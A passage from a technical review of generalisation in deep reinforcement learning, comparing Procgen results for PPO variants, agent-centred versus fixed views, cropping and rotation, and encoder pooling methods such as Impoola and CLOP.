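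Random actions take the agent off its usual path, so it learns to deal with situations it would otherwise never meet. A larger entropy bonus makes the policy more random, which also helps when the most likely action is wrong. Both effects fit the argument of Ghosh and colleagues, who also warn that general-purpose randomness can fail badly. Ideally, an agent would explore only in unfamiliar mazes, but a fixed amount of randomness affects its actions in familiar ones too.

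Cobbe and colleagues also combined cutout, batch normalisation and L2, but the combination did only slightly better than any one of them alone, even though there was still plenty of room for improvement. They suggest that the methods address similar causes of overfitting. All three can make the network less dependent on fine details of the training images, so adding the others to one of them helps less. Level replay changes which levels the agent practises, which may be why it combines better with augmentation.

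The researchers had little success combining added randomness with the other remedies, and could not explain why. Too much noise may have slowed learning, but they did not test this.

### Higher scores do not always mean smaller gaps

A remedy can improve play on new levels without narrowing the generalisation gap. The table below compares results from two studies that used the standard easy test. The first three numeric columns give average returns relative to PPO, with PPO set to 100. The last column gives Moon and colleagues' returns as normalised scores, calculated with the Procgen constants.

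| Method | Training: Raileanu and Fergus | Held-out: Raileanu and Fergus | Held-out: Moon and colleagues | Normalised held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.33 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 | 121 | 0.35 |
| Prioritised level replay | 107 | 128 | 130 | 0.42 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 | 137 | 0.41 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 | – | – |
| Phasic policy gradient | 145 | 152 | 160 | 0.49 |
| Delayed critic | – | – | 185 | 0.51 |
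| Delayed critic with transition task | – | – | 202 | 0.56 |

Suppose PPO scores 10 on a game's training levels and 5 on held-out levels, a gap of 5. If each of the following methods improved both scores by its average amounts, phasic policy gradient would score 14.5 and 7.6, widening the gap to 6.8. DAAC would score 13.1 and 8.1, leaving the gap at 5.0. Level replay would score 10.7 and 6.4, narrowing the gap to 4.3, but its held-out score would be the lowest of the three.

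The generalisation gap can also shrink without any improvement on held-out levels. In BigFish, Ghosh and colleagues found that LEEP had a smaller gap than PPO but about the same return on held-out levels, so LEEP must have done worse on the training levels. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues compare algorithms by their test return after the same amount of training.

The two studies' results differ for some of the methods. DAAC's advantage over PPO fell from 62% to 37% when Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game, and DAAC dropped behind phasic policy gradient. UCB-DrAC's advantage fell from 40% to 21%. Level replay's changed least, from 28% to 30%.

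Averages relative to PPO also weight games heavily when PPO scores close to zero in them. The delayed critic with the transition task scored 25.9 in BigFish, where PPO scored 3.4, and 9.0 in Dodgeball, where PPO scored 1.9. These two games account for nearly two thirds of its 102% average gain. On the normalised scale, this method still ranks first, but the differences between methods are smaller, and UCB-DrAC is barely ahead of PPO.

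Even this method solves only 65% of new levels in Maze and 44% in Heist, well below ExpGen's 83% and 74%. Zisselman and colleagues combined ExpGen with IDAAC and got the best results at the time on the full suite, which suggests that exploration at test time provides a benefit that the other remedies don't.

### What recent results change

More recent Procgen results have not changed these findings. Chen and colleagues' 2026 deep Q-learning method has a mean normalised score of only 0.40, compared with 0.56 for Moon and colleagues' delayed critic with the transition task. PPO has the same score in both studies. The 2026 result is therefore an advance for Q-learning, but not a new high for the easy test. Changes to the image encoder, such as pooling and wider layers, have also raised scores.

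*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPO may stop improving because the policy changes too much in each training cycle, rather than because of poor exploration or a network that has lost its ability to learn, as researchers have often assumed. If the changes are too large for the noisy data in each batch, the policy jumps back and forth around a good solution without settling.

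When an agent stopped improving on a walking task with 512 generated robot bodies, restricting how much its policy could change made it start learning again, and it caught up with agents trained under that restriction from the start. Loosening the restriction made good agents worse. Tuning the learning rate could not make up for policy changes that were too large.

Running more copies of the game at once also helps, because each update then uses more data and the policy changes less often. In Kinetix, a collection of generated two-dimensional physics tasks, agents with the usual settings stopped improving within 10 billion steps and then got worse. With more than a million copies, 512 times the original number, they kept improving for up to a trillion steps.

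These agents were already using a method related to level replay, which selects tasks they can solve about half the time, so good level selection was not enough to prevent stagnation. In a set of robotics tasks, Beukman and colleagues also reduced the number of steps PPO used in each minibatch update from 98,304 to 16,384. This improved PPO enough to shrink a specialised method's lead. Some of the published advantage of new methods over PPO may likewise come from poorly chosen PPO settings, as the 2020 Procgen competition suggested.

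A flat training curve in Procgen is therefore harder to interpret, since it may reflect the PPO settings rather than the game's difficulty. But Beukman and colleagues did not compare training levels with held-out ones, and their analysis covers only tasks with frequent rewards. CoinRun, Maze and several other Procgen games give a reward only at the end of a level.

Their remedy would also need adapting to Procgen's short training runs. With a million copies and 256 steps each, a single training cycle would use about ten times the 25 million steps in the easy test. A tighter limit on policy changes would be more practical, but it could slow learning too much for such a short run.

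## Agent-centred and fixed views of the level

Researchers can also try to improve generalisation by changing the image the agent receives. In an agent-centred view, the image scrolls so that the agent's character always appears in the same place. In a fixed view, the map stays still and the character moves across it. Procgen uses both, depending on the game. In experiments that compared both views of the same game, centring sometimes helped a great deal on unseen levels and sometimes hardly at all.

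### The same scene in two views

The table shows an example corridor nine cells long, with an enemy (E) three cells to the right of the agent's character (A). Dots are empty cells, and # marks the black padding where the image extends beyond the corridor.

| Character's cell | Fixed view | Centred view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `A..E.....` | `####A..E.` |
| 3 | `..A..E...` | `##..A..E.` |
| 6 | `.....A..E` | `....A..E#` |

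In the fixed view, the pair appears somewhere else in every row. In a room of 9 by 9 cells, it could appear in 54 different places. In the centred view, the character is always in the middle and the enemy is always three cells to its right. If an object is at position $q$ on the map and the character is at $a$, a fixed view draws the object at $q$. A centred view draws it at

$$q - a + c$$

where $c$ is the middle of the image.

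The right action often depends on $q - a$, an object's position relative to the character. With a fixed view, the network has to find the character and learn to relate everything else to its position. If there are few training levels, the network may instead learn to deal with enemies only in the places where they appeared in training.

A network could still work out the character's cell from a centred image, because the padding differs from row to row in the table. The layout of walls and platforms gives similar clues. An agent with a centred view can therefore still recognise a training level and memorise what to do there.

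A centred image of the same size also shows less of the level. When the character is in cell 1, the centred view in the table leaves out the last four cells of the corridor. To always show the whole of a level $n$ cells wide, a centred image must be $2n-1$ cells wide, or 17 cells for this corridor.

### Cropping, rotation and first-person views

In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) tested centring, which they call translation, alongside two other changes to the image. They shifted the image until the character was in the middle and filled the empty space with black.

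Cropping keeps only a small area around the character, such as 5 by 5 cells. It also centres the view, because the character is in the middle of that area. The random crops used in image augmentation are different because they vary the character's position in the image.

Rotation turns the image so that the character always faces up, and the actions have to turn with it. If the character is facing right and the agent chooses "up", the program sends "right" to the game. The agent can then approach any object by turning until the object is straight ahead and moving forward, whereas without rotation it needs to learn separately how to approach objects above, below, to the left and to the right.

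A first-person view, as in the game *Doom*, shows the scene through the character's eyes. An agent-centred view can still show the character from above or from the side, as Procgen's centred games do.

### Which Procgen games are centred

Trumpp and colleagues list whether the character can move horizontally and vertically within the image in each of the 16 games.

| Character's position in the image | Games |
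|---|---|
| Stays in one place | CaveFlyer, CoinRun, Jumper, Ninja |
| Moves sideways but stays at one height | Climber, FruitBot, Plunder |
| Moves sideways, with limited vertical movement | BossFight |
| Moves in both directions | BigFish, Chaser, Dodgeball, Heist, Leaper, Maze, Miner, StarPilot |

The three games in the second row differ. In Plunder, the map is still and the player's ship stays at the bottom of the screen. In FruitBot, the level scrolls past the robot. Trumpp and colleagues class Climber's map as fixed, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of their entry, because the map has to move if the character climbs from platform to platform while staying at one height in the image.

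In StarPilot, the scenery scrolls past but the ship can fly anywhere on the screen, so a scrolling view is not always centred on the agent.

None of the four fully centred games uses rotation as Ye and colleagues define it. In CaveFlyer, for example, the ship turns freely in the middle of the image while the caves keep their orientation, so the agent has to work out from the image which way it is facing.

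### The center_agent option

According to OpenAI's documentation, Procgen's `center_agent` option determines whether the image is centred on the agent or shows the full level. The default is True, and the documentation includes the warning "Override at your own risk." EnvPool's *Procgen*, the guide to a version of the games that runs many copies in parallel, gives the same default.

As the table shows, the default setting does not centre the view on the agent in every game, so the code for some games must override the option or interpret it differently. A researcher who changes the setting should compare the images before and after, because the change may have no effect in some games.

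In a game where the option works, it changes more than the character's position. Switching it off in CoinRun would replace a close view of part of the level with a view of the whole level, so the agent would see further ahead but each object would take up fewer pixels. If the agent's score changed, the researcher could not tell whether the cause was centring, the wider view or the smaller objects.

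### Testing the views in four arcade games

Ye and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing centring with and without cropping. They used games from the General Video Game AI framework, a collection of simple two-dimensional games:

- Zelda, the key-and-door game that Justesen and colleagues also used. Agents trained on five hand-designed levels and were tested on 45 others.
- Simple Zelda, which has the key and the door but no walls or enemies. There were 1,190 training levels and 1,190 test levels.
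- Boulderdash, where the player collects ten diamonds and reaches an exit while avoiding enemies and falling boulders. Agents trained on five hand-designed levels, and the 50 test levels came from a generator.
- Solarfox, where a ship that never stops moving collects diamonds while avoiding bullets and the edges of the map. The numbers and types of level were the same as in Boulderdash.

The agents learned with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which is similar to PPO but has no clipping rule. They used a small image encoder with three convolutional layers. For each game and view, Ye and colleagues trained three agents until they stopped improving, which took 200 to 400 million frames. Each agent then played every training and test level 20 times. The table gives the average percentage of wins.

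| View | Simple Zelda: test | Zelda: training | Zelda: test | Solarfox: training | Solarfox: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.4 | 87.7 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 81.0 | 1.1 | 29.5 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 78.7 | 1.0 | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 | 74.0 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 66.7 | 5.2 | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9 | 65.7 | 22.0 | 85.5 | 86.4 |

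In Solarfox, centring alone raised the agents' win rate on new levels from 49% to 86%, a gain several times the variation between agents. Their win rate on the training levels was about 87% with either view. Ye and colleagues point out that success in the game depends on how far the ship is from diamonds, bullets and edges, which a centred view shows directly.

In Zelda, centring raised test wins only from 0.4% to 1.0%, or from about 4 to 9 wins in the 900 games each agent played. This difference is well within the variation between agents. Adding both cropping and rotation raised test wins to 22%, although neither did much without the other. The gap between training and test wins fell from 76 points to 44, and about a third of that drop came from agents doing worse on the training levels.

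Cropping may help because levels share small patterns even when their overall layouts differ. If each cell could only be wall or floor, a 9-by-9 map with the character in the middle would have $2^{80}$ possible layouts, while the 5-by-5 patch around the character would have $2^{24}$, about 17 million. So a new level is much more likely to contain familiar patches than to resemble a training level as a whole. With five Zelda levels and a view of the whole map, an agent can easily memorise each layout, whether or not the image is centred.

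Rotation was harmful in Solarfox. When Ye and colleagues used it alone, agents won only 30% of games even on the training levels. In Boulderdash, agents won at most 1% of games on new levels, whichever view they used, but they also won at most 30% on the training levels, so they had learned too little for the game to be a useful test of generalisation. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents struggled because the screen does not show how many diamonds they have collected.

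#### Always going left

In Simple Zelda, the character starts in the middle of the map. The key and the door are on the left in every training level and on the right in every test level. With the fixed view, agents won all the training games and none of the test games, because they had learned to go left instead of looking for the key.

Centring could not help much here because the character already starts in the middle, so the opening image has the same arrangement in both views. The agent has also still never needed to go right.

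Rotation changes this because the character starts each episode facing a random direction. Suppose the key is on the left of the map and the character is facing down. The program rotates the image 180 degrees so that the character faces up, which puts the key on the right. The training images therefore include keys on every side of the character, so a test level with its key on the right resembles images from training. The rotated view raised the win rate on test levels to 70.5% without new training levels.

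In early experiments, agents still went left even when Ye and colleagues centred, cropped and rotated the view. The character's image rotated with everything else, and the agents used its pixels to work out how far the view had turned and which way was left on the original map. Ye and colleagues removed this information by replacing the character with a plain coloured square.

This substitution always improved test results, so they used it in all the main experiments, including those with the fixed view. Replacing all the other objects with squares too made little difference. The agents used the character's pixels much as the Sonic agents used the on-screen timer.

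### A scrolling view in a grid world

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested generalisation to new instructions instead of new levels. The agent moved around a room of 9 by 9 cells and followed instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". It learned to find and pick up ten objects, but practised putting only three of them on the bed. In the test, it had to put the other seven there.

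Hill and colleagues trained five agents with a fixed view of the whole room and five with a scrolling view of the 5 by 5 cells around the agent. They also built a similar task in a three-dimensional room with a first-person view.

| View | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, whole room | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Scrolling, 5 by 5 cells | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| First-person, three-dimensional room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

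The scrolling view made the task harder to learn but raised test accuracy by 0.20. This estimate is imprecise because there were only five agents per view and they differed widely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.4.

The fixed view was not a handicap in an easier task, where agents had to find an object with a combination of colour and shape that had not appeared in their training instructions. Agents with a fixed view of a grid world scored 0.91 and those in a three-dimensional world scored 0.97, a difference that was not statistically significant.

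#### Was centring responsible?

The scrolling view differed from the fixed view by keeping the agent in the middle and showing less of the room. If the agent and the bed were in opposite corners, the agent could not see the bed and had to remember where it was. Having to remember may have made the agent generalise better.

To test this, Hill and colleagues trained agents with a centred window twice as large as the room, so the whole room was always in view. Test accuracy was 0.64, slightly higher than with the small window. Hiding part of the room was therefore not necessary for the improvement.

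To fit the larger window into memory, the researchers had to reduce the resolution from 9 by 9 pixels per cell to 7 by 7. They also trained agents with a fixed view of the same size and resolution, but did not report those agents' score. The published results therefore do not fully separate the effect of centring from that of the new image format.

The poor results with the fixed view were not caused by the agent being hidden. When the agent picked up an object, the object covered it on the screen, so a single image no longer showed which cell the agent was in. A centred view avoids this problem. Hill and colleagues changed the fixed view so that the agent remained visible behind the object, and test accuracy was 0.38, compared with 0.42 when the object hid the agent.

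They conclude that the agent probably benefits from always appearing in the same place, which need not be the middle. If so, a game such as FruitBot, where the robot stays at one height, may offer some of the same benefit.

Centring alone produced the gain in Hill and colleagues' experiment, but in Zelda it made almost no difference without cropping and rotation. This may be because the tasks differed. Hill and colleagues' room had no internal walls, and the test changed which object the agent had to carry. The Zelda agents had to find their way through new arrangements of walls after training on only five. Centring makes it easier to see where things are relative to the character, but it does not give the agent experience of more layouts.

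### What cropping takes away

Cropping can remove information the agent needs. Ye and colleagues give the example of an enemy that grows stronger over time, which the player should kill early. If the enemy is outside the cropped area, the agent doesn't know to look for it. Ye and colleagues think this problem didn't affect their results in Zelda and Solarfox because actions in those games mostly affect nearby objects.

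A game can display some of the information that an agent-centred view leaves out. In Jumper, the view follows the character through a large level and the carrot may be far outside it, so the game displays a compass showing the carrot's direction and distance. An agent with memory can also learn to keep track of places it has already seen.

Cropping the view in Maze would change what the game tests. An agent that sees the whole maze could plan a route before it moves, but one that sees only a small patch would have to explore, however well it could plan. Its score on new mazes might still rise, because exploration transfers well, as Zisselman and colleagues found.

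### Why comparing Procgen games does not settle the question

CoinRun's view is centred on the agent in both directions, yet agents need thousands of training levels to close the generalisation gap. In RandomMazes, where the view is both centred and cropped, they need tens of thousands. Trumpp and colleagues also see signs of overfitting in their CoinRun training curves.

Procgen results do not clearly show whether centred games have smaller generalisation gaps than the other games. In Raileanu and Fergus's results for PPO in the easy setting, the mean normalised gap is 0.23 for the four fully centred games and 0.26 for the nine games in the last two rows of the classification table. The medians are in the opposite order, at 0.20 and 0.14. Maze and Heist account for the disagreement, as the mean for the nine games falls to 0.13 when these two are excluded.

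Neither comparison isolates the effect of the view, because the games differ in many other ways. Three of the four centred games are platformers that give a reward only at the end of the level, and CaveFlyer gives most of its reward there. Many of the others reward the agent throughout the episode. The centred games also tend to have levels too large to fit on the screen, and their normalisation ranges differ.

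A controlled test would use the same game and training levels for both groups of agents and change only the view. This would be fairly simple in a small maze, but larger mazes are hard to fit into Procgen's images, which are only 64 pixels wide. A maze of 25 by 25 cells has about 2.6 pixels per cell if it fills the image. A centred view that always showed the whole maze would need to be 49 cells wide, leaving 1.3 pixels per cell, which is too few to draw the walls and the mouse clearly. The researcher would have to use larger images and give both groups the same number of pixels per cell.

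## How the image encoder's sensitivity to position affects generalisation

An agent-centred view keeps the character in the same place in the image. Researchers can also change the encoder so that it responds in much the same way wherever objects appear. Trumpp and colleagues did this in the *Impoola* study by adding a single averaging step to the standard Procgen network. Scores on held-out levels rose, most in games without a centred view. But the averaging step also removes most of the network's weights, which could explain the improvement instead.

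### From pixels to feature maps

The encoder's main operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, which in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels with three colour values each. At each position in the image, the network multiplies each of the 27 colour values under the filter by its corresponding weight, then sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. The result is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The results from all positions form a feature map, a grid that shows where the pattern occurs.

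A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position in the image. If a fish moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response to it also moves ten pixels to the right, so the network does not have to learn what a fish looks like separately in each part of the image. A first layer with 32 filters, each with 27 weights and one bias, has 32 × 28 = 896 parameters and produces 32 feature maps. Each filter in the next layer takes all 32 maps as input and can combine simple patterns into more complex ones.

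IMPALA-CNN has 15 convolutional layers in three blocks. Each block starts with a convolution and a max-pooling step, which halves the width and height of the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Two pairs of convolutions follow, each with a shortcut that adds the pair's input to its output. The three blocks shrink the maps from 64 by 64 cells to 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, then 8 by 8.

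The basic version of the encoder has three blocks, with 16, 32 and 32 filters per layer. Researchers widen the network by multiplying these numbers, so the double-width version has 32, 64 and 64 filters, and its last block produces 64 feature maps of 8 by 8 cells.

### Flattening and averaging

To choose an action, the agent needs a list of numbers rather than a stack of maps. IMPALA-CNN gets one by flattening, which means writing out every value in every map: 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers. A linear layer then turns these into 256 numbers, each of which is a weighted sum of all 4,096 plus a bias. The layer has

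$$4096 \times 256 + 256 = 1{,}048{,}832$$

weights. Impoola first replaces each map with its average, a step known as global average pooling:

$$g_c = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} F_c(i,j)$$

Here $F_c(i,j)$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $c$. This leaves 64 numbers, so the linear layer needs only 64 × 256 + 256 = 16,640 weights.

| Double-width network | Flattening | Averaging |
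|---|---|---|
| Numbers entering the linear layer | 4,096 | 64 |
| Weights in the linear layer | 1,048,832 | 16,640 |
| Weights in the whole network | 1,441,680 | 409,488 |
| Linear layer's share | 73% | 4% |
| Multiply-and-add operations per image | 118 million | 117 million |

The averaging network is less than a third of the size but needs almost as much computation, because nearly all of it is in the convolutions.

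After flattening, each cell has its own weights in the linear layer. Suppose one map has a value of 1 in the cell containing an enemy and 0 elsewhere. An enemy in the top-left cell affects the output through one set of 256 weights, while an enemy one cell further right affects it through a different set, which the agent has to learn separately. After averaging, the map's value is 1/64 in both cases, so what the agent learns from one also applies to the other.

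Averaging can preserve the information the agent needs about objects' relative positions, because each cell in the last maps can depend on a large part of the image. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, a follow-up to the Impoola study, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) calculated that each cell's receptive field, the area of input that can affect it, is 141 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a Procgen image. A filter can therefore respond to an arrangement, such as an enemy to the right of the character. The average then indicates that the arrangement is present, but not where it is in the image.

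Some information about position remains after averaging. Convolutional layers pad the edges of the image with zeros, so a filter's output can depend on how far an object is from the edge.

If sensitivity to position causes overfitting, averaging the encoder's final maps over position should help most in games with a fixed view. In these games, each cell of the maps represents a place in the level, and separate weights for each cell make it easier to memorise what to do there. In a centred view, each cell always represents the same position relative to the character, so separate weights are useful.

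### Earlier gains came from larger encoders

Before Impoola, researchers improved generalisation mainly by making the encoder larger. Nature-CNN, the older encoder, has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters. In the CoinRun experiments, the deeper IMPALA-CNN did no better than Nature-CNN on new levels after training on 100 levels, but clearly better after training on 500. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a version of IMPALA-CNN with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many filters, and it did better still. Even larger networks brought diminishing returns and took much longer to train.

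Cobbe and colleagues compared Nature-CNN with IMPALA-CNN at one, two and four times its basic width on the full Procgen suite, using 500 training levels and three runs per game. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. Wider versions of IMPALA-CNN learned faster and scored higher on held-out levels, although the gains were much larger in some games than in others.

A network with more weights does not necessarily overfit more, but where the extra weights are may matter. Doubling the number of filters roughly quadruples the weights in the convolutional layers but only doubles those in the linear layer after flattening. The convolutions hold about 16% of all the weights in the basic network, 27% at double width and 42% at quadruple width. The benefits of widening may therefore come from the convolutions, with the large linear layer contributing little.

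Flattening remains common. Keshari still used it for the baseline encoder in September 2026.

### Averaging improved scores on new levels

The idea for Impoola came from a programming mistake. Trumpp and colleagues were experimenting with pruning, which removes weights during training, and accidentally pruned only the linear layer that follows the flattening step. The agent still performed well, even though that layer kept only a tiny fraction of its weights.

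They then compared flattening with averaging in all 16 Procgen games, with five runs per game, and tested each agent on 2,500 episodes. They tried five learning rates for each encoder at double width, and the same rate was best for both, so the flattening network was not disadvantaged by a learning rate chosen for the averaging network.

In the easy setting, the largest averaging network scored 17% higher on held-out levels than the largest flattening network, with 35% fewer weights (about 1.59 million versus 2.45 million). But the averaging network was also wider, at four times the basic width rather than three, so the 17% difference combines the effect of averaging with that of wider convolutional layers.

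At double width, where both networks had the same convolutional layers, averaging still did better on held-out levels. In the easy setting, the two networks scored similarly on the training levels, so most of the improvement was in generalisation. In the hard setting, averaging also raised the training score.

Averaging also helped when agents trained on unlimited levels, particularly in the hard setting. These agents rarely met the same level twice, so they had little to gain from memorising levels. Averaging must therefore do more than prevent memorisation, and it may also help agents learn the game.

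Averaging also raised deep Q-learning's scores on both training and held-out levels, though they were much lower than PPO's. The team tested deep Q-learning at double width in the easy setting.

Trumpp and colleagues also compared averaging with three other methods for improving large networks:

- Gradual pruning removes the smallest weights during training until only 10% remain.
- ReDo resets neurons whose output stays close to zero.
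- A soft mixture of experts divides the feature maps into pieces and distributes them among several small networks.

Pruning and ReDo did not improve held-out scores. The mixture of experts did, but less than averaging. Trumpp and colleagues point out that pruning and ReDo were developed for Q-learning, and that 25 million steps may be too few for them to help.

### Measuring sensitivity to position in BigFish

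Trumpp and colleagues tested whether averaging made agents less sensitive to position by measuring how much an agent's action probabilities changed when the objects in the image moved. They used BigFish, where the view is fixed and the game's code let them draw the fish and the background separately.

They collected scenes from different episodes in which the agent's fish was near the middle of the image and at least one other fish was present. They moved all the fish together by up to eight pixels in each direction and left the background in place. The fish stayed the same distance apart, and an empty border ensured that none left the image. For each shift, they calculated

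$$s = \sum_{a=1}^{15} \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x')\big|$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the shifted one and $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. A score of 0 means that the shift had no effect on the policy, and 2 is the maximum. Suppose an agent moves right with a probability of 0.7 and up with a probability of 0.3. If a shift changes these to 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

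A translation-sensitivity map shows the score for every shift, and its centre represents no shift. The flattening network's scores rose substantially as the fish moved away from their original positions, while the averaging network's action probabilities were much more stable.

The score measures changes in the action probabilities, which do not always change what the agent does. An agent could appear sensitive to position because it switches between two of a game's redundant actions. A small shift may also change the best action if it moves a fish closer to the edge of the screen, although keeping the agent near the middle reduces this problem.

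Trumpp and colleagues mapped sensitivity only in BigFish. They did not show that averaging reduces it by a similar amount in other games, or that the games with the largest reductions had the largest gains on held-out levels. The argument that lower sensitivity caused the higher scores is therefore incomplete.

### Results in centred and fixed views

The differences between games give some support to the position explanation. Averaging helped most in games without a centred view. Flattening had an advantage only in CoinRun and Ninja, two of the four fully centred games, and mainly early in training in the easy setting. It had no advantage in CaveFlyer, which is also centred.

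In the hard setting, the flattening network lost its advantage in centred games. Its held-out scores levelled off early, and the averaging network finished higher. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that separate weights for each position help agents learn centred games quickly but make it easier to overfit when training lasts longer. The hard setting also changes the levels and the size of the training set, so longer training may not be the only reason.

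The researchers also tried a compromise that averages each quarter of a map separately. This 2-by-2 pooling preserves a feature's rough position, such as the upper left of the image. It gives the linear layer 64 × 4 = 256 inputs and 65,792 weights. In the BigFish maps, it was more sensitive to position than full averaging.

| Encoder | Weights in the linear layer | Held-out scores in games without a centred view | Held-out scores in centred games |
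|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 1,048,832 | Lowest | Ahead early in CoinRun and Ninja |
| 2-by-2 pooling | 65,792 | Between the other two | Similar to flattening |
| Full averaging | 16,640 | Highest | Behind early in CoinRun and Ninja |

These results are for the easy setting at double width, from a subset of ten games. In games without a centred view, held-out scores improved as the encoder kept less information about position, but the linear layer also got smaller, so either change could explain the improvement. The smaller layer alone does not obviously explain the results in CoinRun and Ninja, which have centred views. In those games, full averaging started more slowly, and keeping some information about position helped.

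This evidence is limited because only three of the ten games were centred, and one of them did not fit the pattern. Centred games also differ from the others in their rewards, level size and type of play.

### The case for a smaller layer

Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, independently found that averaging improves performance but explained it differently. They argue that large networks perform badly because of the "bottleneck", their term for the connection between the encoder and the next layer. In their view, the bottleneck works best when it has few inputs and a clear structure, both of which averaging provides.

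The main experiments used Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning, on 20 Atari games. Making every layer four times as wide reduced the agent's score. The researchers then enlarged only the layer after the encoder until the network had as many weights as the fully widened one. The score fell by almost the same amount, which suggests that this layer caused most of the drop.

They also tried three methods of pruning 90% of the weights, and each worked better when applied only to the layer after the encoder than to the whole network. Pruning does not average out positions, because each remaining weight still belongs to a particular cell. A network can therefore improve with fewer weights in this layer, even if it can still respond to an object's position.

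However, these experiments do not show that a smaller layer reduces overfitting to Procgen levels. Atari games have no held-out levels, and Sokar and Castro studied why larger networks scored worse on the games they were trained on. They also found that averaging helped large Rainbow networks on Procgen, but did not compare centred games with the others.

Sokar and Castro's comparison with global max pooling suggests that the layer's size is not the whole explanation. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each map instead of the average, so the next layer has the same number of weights, but max pooling scored lower than averaging on the 20 Atari games. They suggest that an average retains more information because it uses every cell. In BigFish, Trumpp and colleagues found that max pooling reduced sensitivity to position less than averaging did. This is consistent with sensitivity to position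 affecting the scores, but the two results come from different games and algorithms.

### Narrowing the layer without averaging

In their 2026 follow-up, Trumpp and colleagues came closer to testing the two explanations on Procgen. They kept flattening but reduced the linear layer's output from 256 numbers to 50, which cut the layer to about a fifth of its size and left separate weights for every cell. In the easy setting, with networks three times the basic width, training scores fell and held-out scores rose, so the smaller layer reduced overfitting without any averaging.

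Averaging still gave the highest held-out scores, but this does not prove that removing information about position was responsible, because the narrowed layer remained much larger. With standard images, the narrowed layer had 307,250 weights, compared with 24,832 in the averaging network. Matching the averaging network's size would have required reducing the layer's output to four numbers, probably too few to play well. Trumpp and colleagues conclude that averaging helps at least partly because it passes on less information.

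The study's main purpose was to test sharper images, so the team modified Procgen to draw the same scenes at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. Sharper images produce larger feature maps, so the linear layer grows if the encoder flattens them. At quadruple width, flattening gives the layer 2.1 million weights with standard images and 6.4 million at 112 by 112, while averaging gives it 33,024 at every resolution.

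In the easy setting, the flattening network's held-out score peaked at 0.527 with 80 by 80 pixel images and fell at higher resolutions. The averaging network kept improving as resolution increased, reaching 0.674 at 112 by 112, 28% higher than the flattening network's best score. The gap between its training and held-out scores also narrowed, from about 0.30 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest. Higher resolution helped most in games such as StarPilot, Dodgeball, Maze and Heist, where the agent has to see small or distant objects. Training took about 2.7 times as long at 112 by 112 as at the standard resolution.

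Flattening gave a different result in the hard setting. Both encoders improved when the resolution rose from 64 to 96 pixels, even though the flattening network's linear layer more than doubled in size. The benefit of extra detail can evidently outweigh any harm from the extra weights.

Resolution also affected the comparison between views. In Ninja, the averaging network overtook the flattening network as image resolution increased, so some of the flattening network's advantage in centred games may depend on the low resolution of standard Procgen images.

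### Disturbing positions without shrinking the layer

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) introduced CLOP, which makes agents less dependent on exact positions without changing the size of the network. During training, it goes through the cells of the encoder's final feature maps in random order and, with a set probability, swaps each one with a neighbour. It makes the same swaps in every map, so the different features of an object stay together. During testing, it leaves the maps unchanged.

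CLOP has no weights of its own and does not shrink the linear layer, so a change in the number of parameters cannot explain any improvement. Bertoin and Rachelson tested CLOP with PPO in the standard easy setting, but did not compare games by view. The table groups the games by how the character moves in the image and uses their results to show how CLOP changed PPO's normalised score on held-out levels.

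| Character's position in the image | Number of games | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in both directions | 8 | +0.22 | +0.08 to +0.39 |
| Moves sideways, with little or no vertical movement | 4 | +0.04 | −0.03 to +0.10 |
| Stays in one place | 4 | −0.03 | −0.11 to +0.03 |

Performance improved more in every game in the first group than in any of the centred games. The return on held-out levels rose from 4.3 to 19.2 in BigFish and from 6.5 to 9.2 in Leaper. In two centred games, CaveFlyer and Ninja, performance fell on both training and held-out levels. In a centred view, moving a feature changes where an object appears to be relative to the character, so the swaps may have removed information the agent needed.

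This is stronger evidence for the position explanation than the Impoola results, because the layer stayed the same size. It is still a comparison between different games. PPO already scored 9.0 out of 10 in CoinRun, for example, which left little room for improvement. Performance in Plunder also got worse, although its map is fixed. The generalisation gap shrank in Plunder, CaveFlyer and Ninja, so Bertoin and Rachelson suspect that the agents in these games needed more training.

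CLOP also adds noise, which can reduce overfitting whether or not it affects positions. To test how much the type of noise mattered, Bertoin and Rachelson let cells swap with any other cell in the map instead of only with a neighbour. Agents generalised better than with ordinary PPO, but not as well as with local swaps. Approximate positions apparently help agents, even if relying on exact positions makes them overfit.

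Random crops, the image augmentation that Raileanu and colleagues found most useful, work in a similar way. Their version adds a 12-pixel border and cuts out a random 64-by-64 area, which shifts the scene by up to 12 pixels in each direction. Their method then penalises the agent for responding differently to the shifted image. Using crops in every game raised returns by 33% on held-out levels and 13% on training levels, again without shrinking the network.

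### An experiment to separate the explanations

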